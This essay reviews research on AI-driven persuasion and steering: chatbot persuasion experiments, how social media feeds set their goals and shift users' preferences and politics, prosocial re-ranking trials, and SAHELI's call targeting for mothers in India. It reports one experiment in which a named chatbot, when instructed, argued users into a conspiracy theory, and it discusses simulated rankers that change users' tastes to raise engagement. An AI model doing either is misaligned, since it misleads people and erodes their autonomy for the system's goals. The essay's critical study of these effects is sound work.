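The missing experiment would give users of an ordinary chatbot the same slanted answers for several months and tell a random half of them what the company wanted. If the answers influenced both halves equally, critics of hidden influence would have to concede that this steering doesn't depend on being hidden, though they could still argue that the uninformed half had a right to know. If the effect largely disappeared among those who knew, the practice would be much harder to defend as ordinary persuasion, because it would have depended on the company withholding its aim.

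The effect of a notice probably depends on what it tells people. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling a message as written by AI didn't make it less persuasive. Velez and colleagues cite another study, in which a model was less able to persuade people who perceived it as politically biased. If both findings hold up, people care less about whether they are talking to a machine than about whether it has taken a side, which is what a covert steerer hides.

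An experiment to test whether reasons persuade people would keep the length and speed of the replies fixed and vary their quality. One model could give the best relevant evidence while another gave true but irrelevant facts at the same rate. If the irrelevant facts persuaded people nearly as well, the autonomy objection would apply to open argument too, and a notice wouldn't answer it. If they failed to persuade, defenders of steering could say with some confidence that people were weighing what they read.

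Neither result would settle the political objection, which concerns who decides which side the AI promotes. People who hold it might worry less if outsiders could reliably detect covert steering. Velez and colleagues think auditors could do this for chatbots by sending the same questions every week and looking for changes in the replies, where any persuasion has to appear. It would be much harder with a feed that shows each user something different.

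Open persuasion leaves AI companies with the same power over people's beliefs as hidden steering does. In the last of their conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues gave four companies' models the same instruction to argue for a conspiracy theory. Belief rose by 23 points among people who talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and fell by 14 among those who talked to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory. Most people would prefer the second result, but the participants had no say in how either company trained its model.

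## Who sets the goal of a social media feed

The people who use a social media feed don't choose its goal. Some posts have to come first, and every way of choosing them favours something. Showing the newest posts first favours people who post often. Ranking by engagement favours posts that get reactions, and a ranking meant to calm political hostility favours posts that its designers consider constructive. People disagree about whether steering towards social harmony is more legitimate than steering towards engagement, and about who may choose between them.

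Companies have changed the goal before. *Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that around 2011 and 2012 YouTube stopped optimising mainly for clicks and began optimising for watch time. YouTube was trying to make its advertising profitable at the time, and researchers had found that people's behaviour reveals tastes that their ratings miss, so the motive may have been commercial, technical or both. Either way, the company decided what counted as a good recommendation.

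The defence of ranking posts by engagement sounds democratic. Users decide what succeeds by what they click on, so the company needn't hold any opinion about what is good for them, whereas a company that ranks for harmony has to take a view on how citizens should feel about each other. But the feed may have helped to produce the clicks, which weakens this defence.

### How a feed can gain by changing its users

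Take an invented example in which a feed has only calm posts and outrage posts, and shows one user 30 posts in all. She clicks on calm posts 50% of the time. She has a 30% chance of clicking on the first outrage post, but each one she sees adds 5 percentage points to her chance of clicking on the next, up to 80%. For the nth outrage post,

P(click) = min(0.30 + 0.05(n − 1), 0.80).

| Posts | Expected clicks if all are calm | Expected clicks if all are outrage |
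|---|---|---|
| 1st to 4th | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 5th to 11th | 3.5 | 4.55 |
| 12th to 30th | 9.5 | 15.2 |
| Total | 15 | 21.25 |

A short-sighted ranker picks whichever post is most likely to get the next click, so it shows a calm post (50%) rather than an outrage post (30%). Because she still hasn't seen any outrage, those chances stay the same, and she gets 30 calm posts. A far-sighted ranker maximises total clicks over the whole run, so it shows outrage from the start. Compared with showing calm posts, this loses half a click over the first four posts but gains 6.75 clicks from the sixth onwards. Outrage gets more clicks in total over any run of ten posts or more.

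Nobody programmed the far-sighted ranker to change her preferences, but it did, and the company's figures now make the feed look much better suited to her than before. This kind of preference shift need not be bad. The arithmetic would be the same if the second sort of post were string quartets, and she might be delighted to have acquired the taste. Whether she would be depends on her meta-preferences, and her clicks contain no information about those.

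Short-sightedness only partly protects the user. Rankers usually show a few posts at random, and if five of those shown to her are outrage posts, her chance of clicking on the next outrage post is 55%. From then on, the short-sighted ranker shows her outrage too.

Users can also push back. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher, 2025) models people who consume less to limit how far a platform shifts their opinions. If the user in the example got fed up and left after ten outrage posts, the company would get 5.25 clicks instead of 15. But she would have to notice the drift first, and she might well enjoy it.

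*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) distinguishes a change in who uses a service from a change in what a given user wants. An outlet that publishes inflammatory stories may attract people with extreme views and drive moderates away, which raises its average click rate without changing any reader's tastes. Because click rates can rise this way, researchers have to follow the same people over time to find a preference shift.

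### Penalising the change

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose that before launching a ranker, designers estimate how it will change users' tastes. They train a model on records of what users saw and chose, to predict how each user's tastes will change. They then test a new ranker on simulated users and see how their tastes change.

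Deciding which shifts are unwanted is harder. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define a bad shift. Instead they name two reference points that they consider fairly safe: the tastes a user started with, and the tastes she would have developed if the feed had shown her posts at random. If r(u) is how much the posts she chose would engage someone with tastes u, the penalised ranker maximises

r(u now) + ν₁ r(u at the start) + ν₂ r(u after a random feed),

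where ν₁ and ν₂ set the weight of each reference point. An ordinary engagement ranker maximises only the first term. It could overwrite a user's tastes completely at no cost to its score.

The simulation gave these average totals, with all three terms weighted equally for the penalised ranker:

| Ranker | Engagement, by the user's tastes at the time | By her starting tastes | By her tastes after a random feed |
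|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Far-sighted, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted ranker got the most engagement, but from people who were now choosing content they would earlier have got nothing out of. The penalty largely fixed this. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but it fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a drop of about 30% that few companies would accept voluntarily.

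Carroll and colleagues designed their simulated users so that some tastes were easier to satisfy than others and users drifted towards convenient ones. A recommender system could therefore gain by changing users' tastes. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that not every real setting will be like this, and that nobody had yet measured how much systems manipulate preferences in practice. Their simulations show that this incentive can lead a system to manipulate users, and that a penalty can restrain it.

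The penalty also leaves open who should set the goal, because somebody has to choose its reference points. Taken literally, a penalty for moving away from a person's starting tastes would count a new taste for string quartets against the feed. A random feed is another possible reference point, but it isn't obvious that it shows what a person would naturally have become.

### What researchers have found in working feeds

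In 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign encouraging users to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips telling viewers that it was late, and the platform gave these clips a small boost in the ranking between one and five in the morning for a random tenth of users. The boost ended for each user once one clip had appeared. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. Late-night use was 14.75% higher in the group with the boost during the campaign, and still 3.6% higher eight weeks later.

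Luo and colleagues think the ranker had been showing some people too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. The reminder prompted a reaction, the ranker learned from it, and the feed then moved towards games, anime and celebrity news and away from books and current affairs. A few random outrage posts could tip a short-sighted ranker in the same way, but in that invented example the system creates a taste, whereas on Luo and colleagues' account it detected one that was already there. The change in the feed would look much the same in both cases. Researchers could distinguish them by checking whether people respond to the very first such videos at the higher rate, or only after seeing several.

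The study also shows that a good intention has little effect if the ranking has a different goal. The company said publicly that it wanted to help people sleep, but it kept a ranker that maximised use of the app. Luo and colleagues describe the outcome as a better match between users and videos. The match was better in terms of engagement, even though the videos had asked people to put their phones down.

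*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that gives stronger evidence that a feed can change people's views. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid American users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one, and 4,965 finished. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime. They also became 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Among people who started on the algorithm, switching it off had no detectable effect on these views.

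The likely reason is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. Compared with the chronological feed, it showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists. It also showed about 20% more conservative posts and about 3% more liberal ones. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began following conservative activists, and posts from accounts they follow still appear if they return to the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues point out that the two groups had chosen their original settings, so they may have differed in unmeasured ways. The effects also seem to come almost entirely from Republicans and independents.

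So a deployed feed can shift people's political attitudes and the accounts they choose to follow, and the shift can outlast the setting that caused it. The shift could be a by-product of promoting whatever gets likes, or of the owner's preferences. The evidence that a ranker shifts people because doing so raises its score, as the far-sighted ranker does in the example, still comes mostly from simulations.

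### Re-ranking for less hostility

Researchers who want feeds to do good have mostly tried to reduce affective polarisation, which is how much warmer people feel towards their own party than towards the other. They usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100.

In the first large attempts to change polarisation through social media feeds, academics working with Meta altered the Facebook and Instagram feeds of consenting users around the 2020 US election. They tried showing posts in chronological order, removing reshared posts, showing less from like-minded sources and removing political advertisements. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation.

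*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested a much narrower change. The researchers recruited 1,256 X users, who installed a browser extension that could re-order their feeds. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, social distrust and support for undemocratic practices, and the extension targeted posts that expressed at least four of them. It left the feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved the targeted posts far down some participants' feeds and added more of them to other participants' feeds.

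Participants who saw fewer of these posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Seeing more of the posts also increased the anger and sadness people reported while scrolling, and seeing fewer reduced it, but these effects had disappeared by the final survey. Neither version of the feed significantly changed how much people used X, and 74% said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience.

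Stray, Baker and colleagues ran a much larger test, published in March 2026 as *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They used a similar extension to alter Facebook, Reddit and X feeds at the same time, from September 2024 to February 2025. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives, three of which had won a competition among researchers.

| Ranker | What it did | Change in polarisation (standard deviations) |
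|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, identity attacks and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives take unexpected positions | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | Not significant |
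| Add News | Inserted stories on the user's own topics from 95 credible outlets of varied politics | −0.044 |

Across all five rankers, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. On the thermometer, the gap between the parties narrowed by about 1.5 points. Because the gap has been widening by roughly 0.6 points a year, Stray and colleagues describe this as undoing two and a half years of polarisation. The comparison is fair, but it partly reflects how slowly the gap grows. Each ranker was estimated to reduce polarisation, but the study was too small to show which was best.

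People spent about 22 seconds less a day on Facebook, 12 seconds less on Reddit and 19 seconds more on X. The rise on X suggests that a company's existing ranking may not even be the best one for its own business. The losses on Facebook and Reddit were small, but they mean that the paper's subtitle, which describes reducing polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement", is accurate for only one of the three platforms.

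Users also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of the Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankers. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests this may be because the team had no chance to test the rankers on users first, or because reading more news about the other side is depressing. The researchers found no effect on well-being, empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence or knowledge of the news, even though one ranker only added news. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

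Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking. Their extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people scroll on phones. If everybody's feed changed, users who had become less hostile would share less hostile posts, and writers and politicians would adjust to what the ranking rewarded. Those adjustments could also reduce the effect, because people whose income depends on reach would soon learn how to make a partisan post score well for compassion.

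These results are more consistent than they first seem. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarisation whether people switched X's algorithm on or off, which agrees with the Meta studies. The rankings that did reduce it singled out hostile posts or added something specific to the feed. Switching to chronological order is less targeted. It removes the algorithm's choices but keeps the accounts people already follow, including any that the algorithm led them to. Even when effects appear, they are small, and the week-long study's interval nearly reaches zero.

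### The feed that was supposed to be representative

If a feed can show people what their community is really saying, perhaps nobody needs to make it favour harmony or any other goal. William Brady and colleagues tested a feed meant to do this on Bluesky, a service that lets outsiders build their own rankings. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, 2,000 users got an engagement ranking, a chronological feed or the researchers' design.

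According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), the engagement ranking showed people roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. People on the engagement ranking came to think their network was more hostile to the other party, but they didn't post, like or share any differently. People on the new feed saw less toxic content, and after the election they said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people on the engagement ranking did. Stray and colleagues found worse experiences. The results may differ because the new feed muted an unpleasant minority and didn't insert anything people hadn't asked for.

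In Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), Brady says the design involved no "top-down decision about content itself" and only reduced the prominence of a few extreme users who dominate engagement rankings, so that the feed better matched the whole conversation. But according to Northwestern's account, the design also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely, which is a decision about content. The referees had spotted this problem before the experiment began. One wrote, in Nature's *Peer Review File*, that the feed "might be better characterized as the feed intended to be depolarizing", and another remarked that randomly chosen posts would be more representative. The researchers revised the feed, published under the name "diversified extremity", to follow the actual spread of political views on Bluesky, but kept a filter on toxic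 political posts.

None of this makes it a bad feed, but it shows how hard it is to avoid choosing what to favour. Even a random sample of posts would give more space to people who post more. A sample that counted each person equally would give one person's single remark as much weight as another's month of careful writing. One referee thought that a truly representative feed might be the most polarising of the three.

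### Whether harmony is a better goal

Reducing hostility between citizens seems easier to defend as a goal than keeping them on an app. But these experiments give little support to the usual defence of benevolent steering, that it leaves people better off by their own standards. In the longest one, users' well-being didn't change and their experience got slightly worse. Any good such a ranking does goes mostly to the public, much as vaccinating one person protects others, so it needs the kind of justification that public measures need.

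The goal is also more open to dispute than the word "prosocial" suggests. Part of the fall in polarisation that Stray and colleagues measured came from people feeling less warmly towards their own party, and some of them may have good reason to value that loyalty. Anger at the other side is sometimes deserved. Stray and colleagues say they want to make conflict constructive, not enforce agreement, but a classifier has to separate constructive posts from the rest, and it can mistake a furious post about a real injustice for moral outrage for its own sake.

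Piccardi and colleagues used the same tool to make one group warmer towards its opponents and another group colder, and most people noticed nothing. A company that could calm a country before an election could also inflame it, or could calm only one party's supporters, who might then be less inclined to vote. The volunteers in these studies had at least agreed to let researchers alter their feeds. Harmony may be a better goal than engagement, but a company has no more right to impose it without asking users than it had to impose engagement.

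### Simple scores in place of rich values

Surveys of opinion and mood could miss the main harm. In *Automated Influence and Value Collapse*, White (2024) rejects what he calls the control argument, that feeds and advertisements harm people by seizing their attention in a way they can't prevent. Psychologists no longer divide attention neatly into the kind people direct on purpose and the kind that bright or sudden things capture, because past rewards and motives also affect it. Targeted advertising also seems too weak to control anyone. White cites click rates of 44% for the first banner advertisements in 1994 and less than 1% now.

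He replaces the idea of control with what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture. People start with values that are rich and hard to state, encounter a simple, usually numerical version of them, and gradually come to think in terms of that version instead. For example, someone buys a step counter because she cares about her health and ends up caring about steps, or joins Twitter to make friends and ends up watching her follower count.

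Value collapse comes next. People attend to what they value, so once a value has become a number, they stop attending to experiences that would show them what the number leaves out. A man who measures friendship in followers could notice at any time that an evening with one old friend did him more good than a thousand new followers, but he has no particular reason to.

If this is right, the goal of a feed does harm at two points. To rank posts, the company reduces users' wants to clicks and likes. It then shows users the likes, and they come to measure themselves by them. This weakens their autonomy even though nobody has tricked or overpowered them, because their reasons gradually stop being their own.

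The idea that likes replace friendship as users' goal deserves stronger evidence than it has. White relies on experiments in which people who had earned money by finding a certain colour were later slower to find other things when that colour was present. These experiments show only that rewards can steer attention. He also cites simulations by Carroll and colleagues as evidence that recommenders often succeed in manipulating preferences, although Carroll and colleagues say that nobody had measured this in real life. Simple numbers can also help people. A sedentary man who starts counting steps may get fitter, and White accepts that some value capture is harmless. A good test would hide like and follower counts from a random half of users for a year and then ask both groups what they wanted from the service.

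The argument also applies to harmony. A ranking that aims to raise scores on a feeling thermometer replaces good relations between citizens, which are complicated, with a number. If the platform showed people their compassion scores, some would start writing posts to raise them.

### Posts that both sides approve of

Bridging-based ranking promotes posts that win approval from people who usually disagree. Suppose two parties are the same size, and 90% of one party's supporters and 20% of the other's approve of one post, while half of each approve of a second. The first post has more approval overall (55% against 50%), so an engagement ranking would put it first. A bridging ranking might instead score each post by its approval in the less favourable group, which would put the second post first (50% against 20%).

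This is an attractive way to settle who decides, because the company doesn't pick the winning opinions and neither party can push a post to the top alone. Each side in effect has a veto, which is how many constitutions protect minorities.

Bridging, which promotes posts that opposing groups both approve of, still requires someone to choose the groups. A ranking that bridges Republicans and Democrats may do nothing for a disagreement between tenants and landlords, and it gives people who belong to neither party no power to block a post. Bridging also works against anything that one side would rather not hear. An accurate report that a party's leader lied will get little approval from that party, and early campaigns against an accepted injustice rarely please both sides. The approval may also be only a prediction. Diverse Approval used a language model to guess what average Republicans and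 Democrats would value, so no actual Republican or Democrat had approved of the posts.

A small experiment suggests that reducing polarization and improving accuracy require different ways of ranking posts. In the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, Jason Burton and colleagues describe showing 1,000 Americans three-post feeds and asking for their beliefs on six topics before and after. Bridging brought liberals and conservatives closer together on some topics. A ranking designed to improve the group's collective judgement made factual beliefs more accurate. The feed that showed people what their own political side had approved did worst on both polarization and accuracy, and people rated its posts as more insightful.

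### Letting users choose

Another answer is to let each person choose her own ranking. Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge are building GreenEarth, an open-source project meant to let users of Bluesky and related apps choose or create their own prosocial feeds. A user who picks one has agreed to its goal and can switch to something else if it bores her.

Choice is a weaker check on the feeds that most people will use. X already offered two settings in 2023, and 76% of the participants in the study by Gauthier and colleagues were on the algorithmic feed, which was the default. Whoever sets the default therefore decides for most people, and switching later may not undo the effects. The Copenhagen result raises another problem. If people find the most misleading feed the most insightful, many would choose it, and being satisfied with it wouldn't help them notice what they were missing.

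A person's choice also covers only her own screen, and better menus won't protect her from the votes of people who prefer outrage.

The default ranking is therefore the decision that most needs outside authority. The randomly selected boards that Aytac proposes could set the default for the largest platforms, and users could still switch to another ranking. A board might choose engagement anyway, but it would have to say so publicly, and a later board could change that decision.

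## Whether good results justify steering in public health

People disagree less about the goals of public health than about those of social media. Almost everyone wants mothers to be healthy and fewer people to catch flu, and most people trust a clinic or a charity more than a company that sells advertising. If good results can justify steering anywhere, they should justify it here. Someone might still object because the programme left her out, because she accepts the goal but not the method, or because she doubts that the results are as good as the steerer believes.

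### How SAHELI chooses whom to call

The Indian charity ARMMAN runs mMitra, a free service that sends pregnant women and new mothers a recorded health message every week until the child turns one. About 90% of the women live below the World Bank's international poverty line. Many stop listening, and about 22% drop out within three months. A health worker can bring a woman back by calling her to explain what the messages are for or to move them to an hour when she has the phone. But in 2023 about 20,000 women were joining every month, and the charity could make only 1,000 of these calls a week.

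From April 2022, ARMMAN chose which women to call using SAHELI, a system it developed with researchers at Google. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) say in *Decisions and Deployment* that the system benefited more than 350,000 mothers. SAHELI steers by deciding who gets a conversation, and doesn't write messages or talk to anyone itself.

The researchers treat this choice as a "restless multi-armed bandit", a problem named after slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler with many machines and few coins has to choose which levers to pull. Here each woman is an arm and each call is a coin. The bandit is "restless" because women start and stop listening whether or not anyone calls.

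Each week, a woman's state is "engaging" if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and "not engaging" otherwise. The charity can either call her or not. The model therefore needs four probabilities for each woman: her chance of engaging next week from each state, with and without a call. The aim is to have as many women as possible engaging over the long run while making no more than K calls a week.

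Finding the best schedule for thousands of women is too hard to compute exactly, so SAHELI uses a shortcut that the mathematician Peter Whittle published in 1988. Imagine that somebody pays the charity a subsidy λ for every week in which it leaves a woman alone. Her Whittle index is the smallest subsidy that would make the charity indifferent between calling her and not calling her:

W(s) = the smallest λ for which Q_λ(s, no call) = Q_λ(s, call).

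Here s is her current state, and Q_λ is the total future reward, including subsidies, from taking that action now and the best actions afterwards. If a call would do a woman a lot of good, it would take a large subsidy to make skipping her equally worthwhile, so her index is high. Every week the system ranks the women by their index and puts the top K on the list.

The index differs from simple uplift because it looks beyond next week. Write p for the chance that a woman who has stopped listening starts again without a call, and q for the chance that a woman who is listening carries on without one. If a single call raises her chance of listening next week by u, then in total it adds about

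u ÷ (1 − (q − p))

weeks of listening. Suppose one woman rarely comes back unprompted but tends to stay once she does (p = 0.1, q = 0.9), and a call raises her chance of listening by 0.3. The call adds 1.5 weeks. Another woman drifts in and out (p = 0.5, q = 0.6), and a call raises her chance by 0.4. That call adds only about 0.4 weeks, although its immediate uplift is larger. Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021), in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, simulated a population with many women who never return unprompted and many who always do. A rule that looked only one week ahead did worse than choosing at random.

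A new member has no record, so the system estimates her probabilities, which affect her place in the queue, from the behaviour of earlier members with similar details, such as age, schooling, income and who owns the phone.

### What the trials found

In April 2021, Mate and colleagues randomly divided 23,003 women into three groups. For seven weeks, health workers called about 225 women a week in each of two groups, choosing them by Whittle index in one and by enrolment date in the other. The third group received no such calls. Each week, the researchers measured how far the number of women listening had fallen since the start, then added up these weekly drops. The total was 32% smaller in the Whittle index group than in the group without calls (p = 0.044, meaning chance alone would produce so large a difference about 4% of the time). In the enrolment-date group it was only 5% smaller, which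 could easily be chance.

Each group got about 1,575 calls. Calls to women selected by the index produced 622 extra weeks of listening, or about 0.4 per call, while calls made in order of enrolment produced 101, or about 0.06. This suggests that calls do little good unless they go to the right women, but the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.098).

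Later evidence on that comparison is mixed. For *Public Health Calls for/with AI* (2023), Ismail, Thakkar and colleagues spent six weeks with the staff of a programme whose details match mMitra's, although the paper disguises the names. They report that a newer model at first did about as well as calling women in turn.

A further trial, with 9,000 women, compared two ways of training the model. The ordinary method makes the model's predictions as accurate as possible and then computes the indices from them. Decision-focused learning instead adjusts the model to produce the schedule of calls expected to keep the most women listening, even if some predictions get worse. Each method was used to schedule 300 calls a week for six weeks. Compared with making no calls, the ordinary method reduced the drop in listening by 10% and decision-focused learning reduced it by 31%. ARMMAN adopted decision-focused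 learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's distinction between learning and steering applies here, because the charity got better results by training its model to steer.

These percentages describe a smaller decline, and the amounts of listening involved are modest. Verma, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Expanding impact of mobile health programs*, followed 5,000 women for three months after the launch. On average, the women heard about 12 seconds more of the messages than a comparison group. That average includes women whom nobody called, but 12 seconds is only a fraction of a single message, which lasts one or two minutes.

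Extra listening matters only if it improves health. *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it does by randomly dividing 34,453 women into two halves. SAHELI picked women in both halves, but health workers called only the women picked in one of them. Interviewers who didn't know which women had received calls later surveyed some women from each half.

| Survey question | Score without a call | Score with a call | p |
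|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking calcium after the birth | 0.244 | 0.306 | 0.041 |
| Still taking iron after the birth | 0.234 | 0.283 | 0.098 |
| Baby's weight at birth | 0.766 | 0.836 | 0.008 |

If the calcium result is right, about six more women in every hundred were taking the tablets, which would be a good result for one phone call. But the survey scored 22 questions, so chance alone should make about one look significant. Dasgupta and colleagues also describe the iron result as significant, though it misses the usual threshold. The birth-weight question counted only answers of 2.5 (presumably kilograms) or more as correct, so a mother who accurately remembered a smaller baby would apparently have scored nothing. The table also leaves out the last of the three cohorts, in which the calls made no significant difference. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that those women were already listening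 more, which is plausible.

A more serious problem is that the researchers surveyed women in the called half only if they had answered the health worker's call. Of the 4,495 women SAHELI picked in that half, 3,469 answered. The comparison group was not screened this way, and women who answer calls from strangers may also be more diligent about taking their tablets. Matching women with similar Whittle indices reduces this bias but may not remove it.

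The survey also compared calls with no calls, so any improvement in health might have come from the calls rather than from SAHELI's choice of whom to call. Anyone who defends steering by its results needs to show what prediction adds over the best method that doesn't use it, which here would be calling women in turn.

### Women whom the system passes over

Calling the women most likely to respond can mean neglecting those who most need help. Ismail and colleagues found that women often missed messages because a husband had the phone, the credit had run out or the network was poor. These problems are more common among the poorest women, and they also make live calls more likely to fail. The staff who made the calls grew discouraged when nobody picked up. As a compromise, the model left out women who had never answered a message, on the assumption that their numbers didn't work. Verma and colleagues'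 2023 paper describes a similar rule that excluded anyone who hadn't listened to any messages for six weeks.

SAHELI seems to have favoured disadvantaged women among those it could select. According to Verma and colleagues, women with little or no schooling made up 2.8% of members but 5.5% of those selected. Women from households earning 5,000 to 10,000 rupees a month made up about 30% of members and almost 40% of those selected. The quarter of women who had listened least beforehand gained the most listening time, at 39 seconds each.

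This is evidence against the worry that the system serves the well-off, but it can't cover the women the rules exclude. The income figures are also rough. Ismail and colleagues saw hospital staff estimate a woman's family income from her husband's job or from their own impression of her. The charity doesn't record caste or religion, partly to protect women from misuse of the data, so nobody can check whether the system favours one caste over another.

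Even perfect records wouldn't settle whom to call, because the people who respond most may not benefit most, as with the calorie message. Suppose a call gives one woman 0.6 extra weeks of messages and another, who shares a phone, only 0.2. Calling the second woman does more good if a week of messages is worth over three times as much to her, perhaps because she has no other source of advice. Someone who thinks the worst-off have a special claim might call her even if it were worth only twice as much. ARMMAN wants to favour poorer women, but SAHELI's reward counts every engaged woman equally.

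Not answering can have harsher consequences in Kilkari, a much larger service that India's health ministry launched and ARMMAN runs. Lalan, Verma and colleagues (2024) report in *Improving Health Information Access in the World's Largest Maternal Mobile Health Program* that Kilkari automatically drops women who hear less than a quarter of the messages for six weeks running, because it serves over three million women at a time and can't keep calling dead numbers. But more than half of the women who enrolled in Odisha in January 2022 were off the service within six months, and some of them probably could never get to the phone. Lalan and colleagues propose a system that learns what time each woman tends to answer. That would help women who would still be at the bottom of a better ranking.

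A charity could also set aside a tenth of its calls, or 100 of SAHELI's 1,000 a week, for women it picks at random from the silent women. Some calls would reach dead numbers, but the rest would give excluded women a chance and let the charity learn whether the rule that excluded them was sensible.

### What the women knew

The women agreed in writing to receive the messages and live calls, but they don't seem to have been told that a model would decide who got a call. Ismail and colleagues say the charity deliberately kept the AI in the background so that the women's experience of the service would stay the same. For that reason, the researchers interviewed the staff and developers but not the women, so there is little evidence of what the women would think of the model's role.

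The conversation itself is hard to call manipulative. A health worker explains the service, asks what is going wrong and tries to fix it, and the woman can argue or hang up. About half of the 134 people in a follow-up who remembered a call from a year earlier said they (or their wives) listened more regularly after learning more about the service. Others credited a practical change, such as a new time slot. Most of these are ordinary reasons to listen more. Clinics also decide whom to call first without explaining how, and few patients feel deceived.

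Consent is weaker than the signed forms suggest, though. Some women had enrolled during a stressful hospital visit and later mistook the messages for spam. To leave, a woman had to call a particular number and confirm her decision when the charity called back, which many found difficult. Some who had miscarried kept receiving messages about their pregnancy. The live calls helped because a worker who learned of a miscarriage could stop the messages at once. One hospital supervisor reached a man whose wife had died in childbirth and who was still getting the recordings. In such cases the call was useful because it let someone leave, which a measure of engagement would count as a failure.

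Other programmes have told people more. Participants in *NudgeRank* (2024), a study of a health app that sent daily personalised prompts to be more active, had agreed to let it use their data for personalised nudges, though the same agreement covered marketing material. In a trial registered on trials.co, the American health system Geisinger planned to tell some patients that an algorithm had rated them at high risk from flu, and which facts in their records explained this. A simpler option for ARMMAN would be to add a sentence to the recorded messages: "We can't ring everyone, so a computer helps us choose, but you can always ask for a call." Any member can already request a call by ringing the service and hanging up.

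### Flu messages and the value of personalising them

Experiments on vaccination messages are much larger, so they give more reliable estimates of the effect. In the autumn of 2020, Katherine Milkman and colleagues sent 689,693 Walmart pharmacy patients either one of 22 text reminders or no text. The texts raised vaccination by 2.0 percentage points on average, and the most effective one told patients that a flu shot was "waiting for you". *A Randomized Trial of Behavioral Nudges Delivered through Text Messages* (2022) describes a test of 19 messages on 74,811 adults with upcoming doctor's appointments. The average gain in that trial was 1.8 points, according to *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?* (2024).

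Neither trial personalised its messages, so a steerer could achieve these gains by sending everyone an ordinary message. Researchers who later reanalysed the appointments trial with machine learning estimated that matching messages to patients could have produced up to three times the gain. Such estimates are prone to the winner's curse. Suppose that 22 messages all work equally well, each adding 2 points, but that a small group of patients gives estimates with a standard error of 1 point. The message with the highest estimate will then appear to add about 3.9 points, with the extra 1.9 due to chance. A system that picks the apparent winner for every type of patient can therefore greatly overestimate its gains, and will do less well than expected when it sends the messages again.

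*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) demonstrates the problem with the pharmacy data. Choosing whatever appeared to work best for each patient was predicted to raise the vaccination rate by 20%, but it gave no significant improvement among patients held back for testing. A more cautious method, designed to find gains likely to hold up in such a test, raised the rate by an estimated 4%, or roughly one percentage point, since about a quarter of the patients had been vaccinated by the cutoff date.

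The AEA RCT Registry's *A Prospective Randomized Trial of Personalized Nudges to Increase Influenza Vaccinations* (2024) describes Geisinger's plan to test personalisation directly. About 90,000 patients would be divided among no message, a plain reminder, the best message from the earlier trial (that a vaccine was "reserved" for the patient) and a message that an algorithm picked for each person. Comparing the last two would show what the algorithm adds. Enrolment was due to end in December 2024, but the registry lists no results. The planners expected to detect a difference of 1.1 points between messages. Personalising the texts added only 0.6 points in the invented vaccination example, and even a trial of this size could easily miss a gain that small.

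Knowing whether a patient got a flu shot last year may be more useful than having an elaborate profile of them. UCLA Anderson Review's *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All Nudges* describes a 2026 paper by Ilana Brody and colleagues on an experiment with nearly three million pharmacy customers. A reminder raised vaccination by about 1 percentage point among people who had got a flu shot the year before. Among people who hadn't, a short informative text worked no better than a reminder. The pharmacy had insisted that the information fit in a text. In a smaller trial, a two-minute video correcting misconceptions about the vaccine raised vaccination among unvaccinated people by 3.8 percentage points.

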